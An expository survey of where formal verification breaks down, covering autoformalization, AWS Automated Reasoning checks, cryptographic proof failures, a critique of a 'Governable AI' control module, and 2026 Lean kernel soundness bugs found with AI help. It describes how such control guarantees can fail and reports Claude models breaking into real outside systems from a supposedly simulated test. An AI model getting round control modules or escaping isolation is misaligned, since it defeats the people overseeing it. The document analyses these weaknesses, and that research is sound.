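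A cautious encoder can also prevent agents from completing ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks, the monitor allowed agents only to read certain records. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Of the requests it stopped during attacks, 13% used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

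### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Sankar and colleagues had an AI draft their Lean rules from the English policy, then corrected the rules by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that automates much more of this work. Companies use it to test whether a chatbot's answers agree with their written policies.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service works. First, a language model divides the policy document into passages and turns each into variables and logical rules. The service combines these into one formal policy, M, which an expert can inspect, test and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises P, the facts of the customer's case, and a conclusion C, the chatbot's claim.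 A solver compares the translations, and by default the service goes ahead only if all of them agree. The solver then checks the claim against the policy:

- the answer is valid if M and P together imply C;
- it is invalid if M and P together imply that C is false;
- it is "satisfiable" if C could be either true or false.

The solver is good at the kind of reasoning that language models get wrong. In one example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The park's pricing policy includes a seasonal price, a discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy for less than their face value. The solver found that the visitor could get in for about $35.34 by buying $15 of credit for $9. Two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

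AWS has made strong public claims for the service. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate and said the tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". When the service became generally available, AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the 99% figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

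The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper is for something they call soundness, which is not accuracy in the ordinary sense. They tested the service three times on each of 563 questions with answers, making 1,689 decisions. It approved 169 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones. It withheld approval from 962 correct answers and 548 incorrect ones. These counts give very different percentages depending on the question:

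| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals, out of all decisions | 99.4% |
| Precision | Correct answers, out of those approved | 94.4% |
| Accuracy | Right decisions, out of all decisions | 42.4% |
| Recall | Answers approved, out of all correct answers | 14.9% |

A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report recall. They argue that a company needs to know how often any given request will lead to a wrong approval, and that an unapproved answer can be revised or passed to a member of staff. This is reasonable for the company, but precision is more useful to a customer who has received an approved answer. By that measure, about one approval in 18 was wrong on this test.

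The advantage over simply asking language models was also modest. Three language models acting as judges, which had to agree, reached 92.4% precision and approved 32.4% of the correct answers. The formal service wrongly approved 10 answers, compared with their 30, but it also approved less than half as many correct ones.

These results come from policies that no person had corrected, and most of the incorrect answers were mechanically altered versions of correct ones. In a smaller case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert correction raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The corrected version approved only 20 answers, so finding no wrong approvals among them is weak evidence that wrong approvals are rare.

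The refund study also shows how a translation goes wrong. The airline's document began with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. It later listed exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The translator turned the rule and the exception into two rules that both always applied, so a passenger refused boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver flagged the case as impossible, which led the experts to the error. The solver could not have flagged an exception that the translator had left out.

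The guarantee also covers only what the policy has variables for. For example, AWS explains in its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service only reports its findings, so the company has to decide whether to block an answer.

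### How far to trust a translation into logic

A solver's answer is weak evidence of whether a translation was right. For example, if the rule is "customers over 65 get a discount" and a translator writes "under 65", a solver checking whether anyone can get the discount will return "yes" for both the correct and the incorrect version.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), some of them Amazon researchers, examined a benchmark of 950 translations by language models. In 260 of them (27%), the solver gave the expected answer although the formula was not equivalent to the reference translation. This is not an error rate for any product, because the benchmark is not a sample of real use, and reference translations can also have faults. But the result shows that checking only the solver's answer would miss many bad translations.

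Another approach is to translate back and forth. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a study from outside Amazon, applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. Repairing the step that seemed to have failed raised the pass rate to between 79% and 95%. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better.

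Passing is only moderate evidence of a good translation. A separate program, which itself makes mistakes, compared the original English with the translated-back version and found a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and about 29% of those that failed. More fundamentally, both translations into logic can be wrong in the same way. If the first drops a condition, the English version made from it will lack the condition too, and the second formula will match the first. Exceptions to rules often caused trouble, as in the airline study.

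Singh and colleagues compared several methods, including a round-trip check, by how often each ranks a faithful translation above an unfaithful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the round-trip check scored only 0.578. A language model they trained for the task scored about 0.95 on the same data. But the model estimates whether a translation is faithful and doesn't prove it, so using it reduces the risk of a bad translation without removing the translator from the trusted base.

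Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that any method has to trust some judgement that a formula fits a sentence. They try to make that judgement easier and its errors less dangerous. If a system is going to enforce a formula, the formula doesn't have to be equivalent to what people meant. It only has to be sufficient:

formula implies intended rule

A formula that is too strict will block some acceptable behaviour but won't permit a violation. For example, a rule might require all requests to a payment service to be authenticated. One candidate formula requires a certificate and a signed token, a weaker one requires only the certificate, and a still weaker one accepts any valid credentials. A solver ranks the candidates by strictness. The system starts from a strict candidate that satisfies the rule and considers weaker ones in turn. At each step, it asks a language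 model whether the extra requests that the next formula would allow still satisfy the rule. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly answers "yes", because a wrong "no" leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen formula is sufficient if every "yes" from the language model is right. Both work at AWS, and they tested the method on 20 security rules from Amazon's cloud. Experts judged all 20 formulas safe to enforce. Choosing the formula that most translations agreed on gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases, which is a reason for caution about agreement between models. Asking the same language model about each whole formula, without the step-by-step comparison, was also unsafe in 25% of cases. On a further 152 rules, they found three unsafe formulas, which shows that the language model sometimes wrongly answers "yes". There may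 have been more unsafe formulas, because they inspected only the cases that an AI judge had flagged.

Things are different when the statement to translate is already formal. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, wants agents to attach cryptographic proofs to selected actions, showing that those actions meet a policy. This requires turning logic into arithmetic. In Gabbay's scheme 0 stands for true and any positive number for false, so the statement "x = 3 and y = 5" becomes:

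(x − 3)² + (y − 5)²

This expression is 0 exactly when both equations hold. For "or", one multiplies the two squares instead of adding them. Gabbay proves that the translation preserves truth for all of a small logical language, which is possible because both sides are mathematical. But a certificate covers only the formal claim. Gabbay points out that it doesn't show that the policy was well chosen or that the translation program is free of bugs.

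### Perception and world models

The collision avoidance networks in the previous section received an intruder's position and speed as numbers, and Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors reporting those numbers were perfect. A self-driving car has to work out such facts from images. Proving that its network always recognises pedestrians first requires a formal definition of "the image shows a pedestrian", which is hard to write.

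An image is a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show pedestrians. Networks learn to recognise pedestrians from images that people have labelled, but a proof about all images needs a definition that also covers the unlabelled ones. A second network could serve as the definition, but then the proof would show only that the two networks give the same answers. The robustness proofs described earlier avoid the problem by requiring only that the network's label stay the same under small changes to the image, not that it be correct.

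Better definitions would not solve the whole problem, because the image may not contain enough information to determine whether a pedestrian is there. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same image as a person standing in the road.

One way around this is to leave the image out of the theorem. Engineers write a contract for the perception system, which limits how far its reports may be from the truth. For example:

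for every pedestrian at a true distance d of up to 50 metres, |reported distance − d| ≤ 2 metres

They can then try to prove that the car stops in time for every report that the contract allows. The proof covers every error of up to two metres, whatever the image looked like. People can measure the true distance, unlike the content of an image, so they can test whether the perception system meets the contract. But the contract remains an assumption. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian, it has broken the contract, and the proof no longer gives a reason to think the car will stop.

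Testing can put a statistical bound on how often the contract fails. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is a weak bound for a camera that takes ten images a second, because it still allows an average of about one failure every 100 seconds.

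The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. At 95% confidence, the bound is about three in a million. They point out that even this might stop being true if other drivers got used to self-driving cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

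Using several sensors can give a much stronger bound, but only with a further assumption about how their failures are related. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million. But thick fog could impair both at once, so their failures may not be independent. If they always failed together, the bound would still be one in a thousand.

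A world model is an encoder on a larger scale, since it turns the surroundings and their possible futures into formal objects. As with perception, there is no formal description of a real street to compare it with. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to allow too much rather than too little. A model might, for example, let pedestrians step out in any direction at any speed up to that of a sprinter. A proof that covers all of these movements also covers what a real pedestrian does, so nobody has to predict it.

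It is hard to decide how much the model should allow. If a pedestrian can appear anywhere on the road at any moment, only a stationary car can be proved safe. A useful proof requires restrictions, such as a top speed for pedestrians or a minimum distance at which they become visible, and each restriction is another assumption about the world that we have to trust.

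## The attacker and the environment: lessons from cryptographic proofs

Attackers study a world model to find out what it leaves out, unlike the pedestrians that a self-driving car's model has to allow for. Cryptographers have been proving theorems about systems under attack since the 1980s, and over the same period other researchers have looked for gaps between those theorems and real use. Several proofs turned out to rest on assumptions that real use did not meet, and a few were wrong.

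### What a security proof states

A security proof describes a game between a system and an attacker. The rules list the attacker's powers, such as reading and altering every message on a network. They also define winning, which might mean learning a secret key or passing for somebody else. The theorem usually has this form:

if problem H is hard and the parts behave ideally, then for every attacker A with powers W, Pr[A wins] ≤ ε

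H is a problem that nobody knows how to solve in feasible time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The usual proof method is a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a program that solves H. If no feasible program solves H, then no feasible attacker wins. The bound ε is tiny but not zero, because an attacker could always guess the key by luck. Nobody has proved that the problems used in practice are hard. The evidence is that many capable people have failed to solve them.

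"The parts behave ideally" can mean several things. In the symbolic model, encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif can search symbolic models for attacks largely automatically. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits, attackers are programs with limited running time, and the proof has to bound the probability that an attacker succeeds. This model is closer to real cryptography, though its proofs often still treat some component as ideal.

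### Needham–Schroeder: an attacker with an account

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that two computers, A and B, could use to confirm each other's identity over a network. Leaving aside the steps for fetching keys, it has three messages, each encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it:

1. A sends B its name and a nonce Nₐ.
2. B sends back Nₐ with a nonce of its own, N_b.
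3. A sends back N_b.

A nonce here is a random number meant to be used only once. Only B can read the first message, so when Nₐ comes back, A has reason to think it has reached B. The third message gives B the same assurance about A. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a formal logic and concluded that the two nonces would be secrets shared by A and B. Their logic dealt with the beliefs of honest participants.

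Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, also allowed the intruder to be an ordinary user of the network, with whom others might start sessions in good faith. Under that assumption the protocol fails, because the intruder can use A's honest replies to impersonate A in a separate session with B. If B is a bank, the intruder can order a payment out of A's account. The attack doesn't require breaking any encryption, and the flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

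Lowe repaired the protocol by adding B's name to the second message, so that A can tell whose reply it is reading. At first Lowe only conjectured that the new version was safe. A year later, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe checked a small system by machine and then proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

That proof still assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure with real cryptography. They described the earlier proofs as resting on "unfounded abstractions", which is harsh given that the assumption turned out to be justified in this case.

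### WPA2: two proofs and the step between them

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s, has two main parts. In a four-message handshake, a device and an access point (usually a router) confirm that they know the same secret and derive a fresh key. An encryption layer then uses that key to protect the traffic.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, analysed the handshake. They concluded that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is dealing with, even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Separate proofs covered the encryption methods, on the condition that no nonce serves twice with the same key. WPA2's encryption nonce is a packet counter, which starts at zero when the device installs the key, meaning when it begins to encrypt with it. Put side by side, the results were:

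- handshake: the key k is secret;
- encryption: if k is secret and no pair (k, nonce) occurs twice, the traffic is confidential.

Nobody had proved that no pair occurs twice, and pairs could repeat without contradicting either theorem. The standard allowed a device to reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counter to zero. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could trigger this and then decrypt traffic. The reinstallation could also happen without an attacker, if interference destroyed a handshake message at the wrong moment.

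Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the oversight to researchers studying the two parts in isolation, because combining them produces too many cases for people to reason about. It also blames the IEEE, the body behind the standard, for drafting in private and never describing the handshake's states formally. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out that the 2005 model left out the properties of the encryption layer. The model also included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter never decreases, which is not true of every device that follows the standard. Finally, it treated the protocol as a linear sequence of messages, without the repeats and returns that the standard permits. Any one of these simplifications was enough to hide the problem.

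The first repairs had no proof behind them. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with an informal argument, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants that got around both. Cremers and colleagues then built a model in Tamarin that included the handshakes, a power-saving sleep mode and the encryption layer. They also dropped the assumption of perfect encryption, so that an attacker in the model gains something whenever a nonce repeats. Without patches, the model exhibits the 2017 attacks. With two patches, Tamarin could prove that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides:

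1. A device must not reset the nonce of a key that it has already installed.
2. A device must delete the current group key, which protects broadcast messages, before it enters sleep mode.

Most of the proofs ran automatically in about two hours, and nearly all of that time went on two lemmas about nonces, which earlier analyses had left out. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that they neither proved nor disproved that a device can be made to reinstall a group key, and that their model doesn't cover mistakes by the makers of particular devices. One such mistake, a flaw called Kr00k in some Wi-Fi chips, became public in the same year. Libraries of verified cryptographic code have also had bugs.

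### Selfie: a key with one client and one server

TLS secures most connections on the web. In one mode of version 1.3, released in 2018, the two sides authenticate each other with a pre-shared key, a secret installed on both machines beforehand. Several research groups had published security proofs for TLS 1.3 that included pre-shared keys, but in 2019 Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, found a case where authentication fails. If a machine acts as both client and server with the same key, an attacker on the network can connect it to itself instead of its partner. Machines in peer-to-peer networks commonly play both roles.

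The proofs assume that exactly one client and one server know each key, and that the two never switch roles. The TLS standard did not require this, but Housley, Hoyland and colleagues' *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (2022) later included it as official advice.

*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019), written by a co-author of one of the analyses, explains how two different models both missed the problem. The symbolic model had a faulty specification, which counted authentication as correct if the key linked any of its rightful holders, so a client that authenticated itself to itself passed. The computational model misrepresented the environment by allowing each key only one client and one server, a safeguard that the real standard lacked. A second analysis with a different method did not help here, because each analysis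 missed the problem for a different reason.

How much this matters depends on how people use the keys. According to nadim.computer, the practical danger is very small, because an application that receives its own messages back will most likely treat the data as corrupt and stop. That seems right for an ordinary client and server. But the same assumption fails more seriously when many devices share one key, as cheap connected devices sometimes do. Housley and colleagues point out that TLS then shows only that the other side belongs to the group, and that any member can impersonate any other.

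The repair was mainly to write the assumption down. Drucker and Gueron added it to the formal model, so the theorem now holds for TLS 1.3 as it stands but covers fewer cases. The 2022 guidance requires that each key be used by only one client and one server, unless the application takes other precautions, such as having the two sides exchange identifiers after the handshake. The IETF, the standards body responsible for TLS, has also specified a way to derive separate keys from a shared one, with an appendix on Selfie. These measures still rely on the person who installs the keys to follow a rule, and a ban on sharing keys probably can't be enforced, according to nadim.computer.

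### Errors in the proofs: OAEP and OCB2

In those three cases the reasoning was sound, but the problem was in its assumptions. Sometimes the reasoning itself is wrong. OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994, scrambles a message with random data before it is encrypted with RSA or a similar method. Cryptographers took the accompanying proof to mean that OAEP, combined with any method from a broad class, resists an attacker who can get other messages decrypted. OAEP entered widely used standards because of this.

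In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup found a gap in the argument and gave strong evidence that no proof of the usual kind could close it for the whole class. Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern then showed, in *RSA-OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2001), that OAEP combined with RSA is still secure because of a special property of RSA, though their bound was much weaker than the original. As far as anyone knows, people who had used OAEP with RSA were safe, but for several years they relied on a proof that did not establish this.

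OCB2, a method of encrypting a message and protecting it from tampering in a single pass, had a flawed security proof. Rogaway published the method and its proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages with very little effort, and others soon extended the result to reading encrypted messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering, 2019) traces the error to the last block of each message. The proof combined two versions of a component, which is safe only if the system never uses them together in certain ways, and OCB2's treatment of the last block broke that condition. A small change to that treatment restores the proof, and the other versions of OCB do not have the flaw. The international standard no longer includes OCB2.

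Few people read cryptographic proofs line by line. The error had gone unnoticed for 14 years in a proof published by a leading specialist, even though an international committee had reviewed the scheme it covered.

### Ideal random functions and real hash functions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Real hash functions are hard to reason about, so many proofs replace them with an ideal random function. This function gives every new input an independent random output, and an attacker can learn an output only by querying the function. Cryptographers call this the random oracle model. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* describes it as a "heuristic", which is fair because no real program behaves this way.

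Many systems for proving facts about a computation begin as a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover makes a claim, the verifier answers with a random challenge, and a cheating prover will probably be caught because it couldn't predict the challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transform (1986) replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone and anybody can check it later. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) explains that the transform is secure in the random oracle model if the original conversation has state-restoration soundness. Roughly, this means that cheating stays hard even for a prover who can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again.

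A real hash function is a short public program, whereas an ideal random function has no description shorter than the list of its outputs. Other programs can therefore contain the real hash function, including the program a proof is about. In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi used this difference to construct schemes that are secure with an ideal random function but insecure with every real hash function. For years, though, researchers knew of such failures only in schemes designed to fail.

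*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard and popular protocol for proving the results of computations. Whichever hash function the protocol's designer picks, there are programs for which a dishonest prover can produce an accepted proof of a false result. Any program can be rewritten to have this defect without changing what it computes. Any security guarantee that still holds for the protocol must therefore depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

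Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the vulnerable cases "still highly contrived", but adds that the result rules out general proofs of security for Fiat–Shamir. Both points seem right. An honest developer is unlikely to write a vulnerable program, but an attacker who can choose the program might write one deliberately. Fenzi has since studied similar limits for computations written as R1CS, a common format that represents a program as a list of equations.

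There is no general repair, since changing the hash function doesn't help, so developers have to argue for the security of each protocol and each class of programs separately. The problem also matters for the certificates that Gabbay proposes for AI agents' actions and for cryptographic proofs that a particular network produced a particular output, because both depend on proof systems of this general kind, many of which use Fiat–Shamir. Gabbay says that a certificate holds only within the soundness bounds of the underlying cryptography.

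### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes had drawn a general conclusion from cases like OAEP well before OCB2 fell. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which circulated from 2004, they argued that the phrase promises too much. The theorems are conditional, their definitions may not match the attacks that matter, and errors can go unnoticed for years. They also objected that many reductions are loose. Suppose a reduction turns an attacker who wins with probability ε into a program that solves H with probability ε/q, where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes. If nobody can solve H with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, and q is 2⁶⁰, the theorem gives:

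ε ≤ 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

That is about one in a million, which is poor protection for a system under constant attack. A designer could compensate by using longer keys to make H harder, but designers often choose key lengths as if the reduction lost no security.

Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism rested on philosophical mistakes and on misconceptions about theoretical research. Koblitz and Menezes had the better case on the wording, because "provably secure" suggests more than a conditional bound. But the proofs are still useful. For instance, the condition on nonces in the encryption proofs made it easier to see why reinstalling a key matters so much.

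Cryptographers have since answered part of the criticism in practice. *Beyond Provable Security* (Barthe, Grégoire, Lakhnech and Zanella Béguelin, 2011) gave a machine-checked proof of OAEP's security and corrected small errors that had remained in the published proofs. A checker would also have rejected the faulty step in the OCB2 proof. But it could not have detected that the 2005 WPA2 model left out key installation, and some of the analyses that missed Selfie used automated tools.

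A better answer to missing assumptions is to let the analysis shape the design. Researchers studied drafts of TLS 1.3 while the designers could still change them. Earlier versions had suffered a series of serious attacks, and nadim.computer describes how the designers responded by removing weak options and simplifying the protocol, while formal analyses checked that whole classes of attack no longer worked. Some of those analyses covered networks where version 1.2 was still running alongside. The blog suggests that this process is why the remaining attacks involve odd situations, such as a client talking to itself. However, its author worked on the analyses, and there is no version of TLS 1.3 designed without proofs to compare. By contrast, WPA2's designers shared counters among several mechanisms in unusual ways, and Cremers and colleagues suspect that this is why nobody had analysed the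 whole protocol in detail before them.

### "Governable AI" and the hash that never collides

Claims about AI can depend on the same kinds of assumption. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to control even a superintelligent AI by passing all its commands through a "rule enforcement module" on a separate device. The module checks each command against human-written rules and changes or blocks any command that breaks them. Digital signatures are supposed to stop the AI from replacing the module or the rules. The paper offers a formal proof that this works against an attacker of "infinite intelligence", and calls the mechanism unbreakable under its premises.

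One of those premises is:

for all x and y, hash(x) = hash(y) if and only if x = y

No fixed-length hash function satisfies this. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so among any 2²⁵⁶ + 1 different files, at least two must have the same hash. Wang and colleagues set aside an "astronomically small probability" of such a collision in the accompanying text, but the formula does not include this exception. Taken literally, the theorem is vacuous for every hash function used in practice.

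Eight of the proof's nine steps depend on this premise. The first step concludes that a signature check succeeds only for the exact file that somebody signed, and seven others build on that conclusion. The remaining step restates the assumption that the module does what its designers intended.

The argument can be repaired by adding assumptions and weakening its conclusion. Cryptographers normally assume collision resistance, meaning that collisions exist but no attacker with feasible computing power can find one. With that assumption, and a similar one about forging signatures, the argument would support the conclusion that such an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an altered module or rule file accepted. Signed software updates already offer much the same protection.

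Wang and colleagues argue that even an attacker of infinite intelligence could only try keys one by one, which they calculate would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years if everyone on Earth contributed a powerful processor. But nobody has proved that trying every key is the best attack. They define their attacker as able to compute optimal strategies, so it would find any faster attack that exists. A large enough quantum computer would make one possible for all three of the hard problems they name: factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic-curve discrete logarithms.

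Even if the cryptography were treated flawlessly, the safety claim would still rest on two other premises: that the module's software is correct, and that there is a set of rules under which every command the module lets through is acceptable, whatever the state of the system. The second premise is almost the same as the safety claim itself. The signatures ensure that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed, which is useful but doesn't make the rules good. Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is outside their scope. They also want people to write the rules in near-natural language, which adds a translator into formal rules to the trusted base.

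The experiments support the modest version of the claim, but none involved a capable attacker. A small language model planning routes across grids succeeded in 90% of runs on the smallest and 10% on the largest. When the module rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, the model succeeded every time. In other tests, the operating system refused to load an altered module or rule file.

As with PocketFlow, the guarantee also assumes that the AI has no way around the module. People can be wrong about this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. Those tests involved no proof, but a theorem that assumed isolation would not have applied to them.

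## The proof checker: kernels, axioms and independent checking

A proof checker goes through every line of a proof, unlike the readers who missed the errors in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs. This matters more as proofs grow. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, and no person is going to read all of it. Anyone who relies on such a proof is relying on the checker. In 2026, people using AI models found several ways to make widely used checkers accept false theorems.

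### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, people and AI systems mostly build proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in steps automatically. A tactic can be complicated and full of bugs, but it has to produce a complete proof in Lean's core language, which the kernel then checks from scratch. The Lean Language Reference therefore says that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness.

The core language is small. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, describes it with six kinds of expression and 13 typing rules, to which Lean adds rules for data types. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type rule by rule and compares it with the statement. One of the rules is:

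if f has type A → B and a has type A, then f(a) has type B

One of the kernel's rules says that a function applied to a suitable input gives an output of the expected type. In logic, the same rule is the step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B". Other rules let the kernel calculate, so it can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by reducing both sides to the same number.

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of anything, including that an unsafe program is safe. People who test kernels therefore look for proofs of False that the kernel accepts.

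Some verification tools lack a small kernel. Dafny, which Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow, sends its proof obligations to an automated solver and accepts the results without checking them, so its users have to trust much more code.

### Logic, code, axioms and display

Even with a small kernel, the logic itself has to be consistent. Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended with some axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. That proof doesn't directly apply to some features added since, such as nested data types. As of January 2026, nobody had produced a machine-checked version of the soundness proof, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

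The kernel's code has to implement that logic correctly. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types and quicker access to the fields of a record, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. The kernel also depends on outside code such as GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Bugs in old versions of GMP could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases.

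The kernel accepts every axiom without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which the manual describes as benign, but a file can declare more. If someone adds the axiom "this program is safe", the kernel will accept a one-line proof that the program is safe. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, called "sorry", also counts as an axiom. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so a reader can find any added axioms without reading the proofs.

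Some axioms come from calculations. A proof may need to confirm that a condition holds in each of a million cases. The kernel can do this by applying definitions one step at a time, but this is slow. With an option called native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and any fast hand-written code that the compiler substitutes for a function's logical definition. Up to version 4.28, all such calculations relied on a single general axiom. Since version 4.29, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, each calculation gets its own axiom, so a reader can see which answers came from compiled code.

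Finally, a person has to understand what the theorem says, and the display can mislead them. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a line that looks like a famous theorem may mean something trivial. Lean's editor puts blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it. The ticks apply to the statement as the file and its imports define it, which may differ from what a reader takes it to mean. They also appear when the proof uses a lemma from elsewhere whose proof is unfinished.

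### Soundness bugs found in 2026

Rocq, formerly called Coq, is an older proof assistant whose logic is similar to Lean's. In March 2026, Stérin, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and hints from experts, found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Carneiro explains that regular news of such bugs in Rocq was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel.

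But an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a kernel has no bugs. In May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero made the usual claim in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. Within two months, that claim turned out to be too strong.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such programs already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) concludes that the bug created no new line of attack.

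The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the proof was wrong.

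skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the Lean developers' account at length, explains what happened. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, one part of the definition dropped out before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid expression could hide there. The software that reads ordinary Lean files would have caught the expression, so the bug was open only to a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day as version 4.32.2.

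Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, for which a fix already existed. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. The part that Lean didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had recently become available.

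Listing the axioms would not have exposed the fault. The security company VulnCheck notes in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* that the resulting proof of False depends on no axioms. VulnCheck rated the bug as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10.

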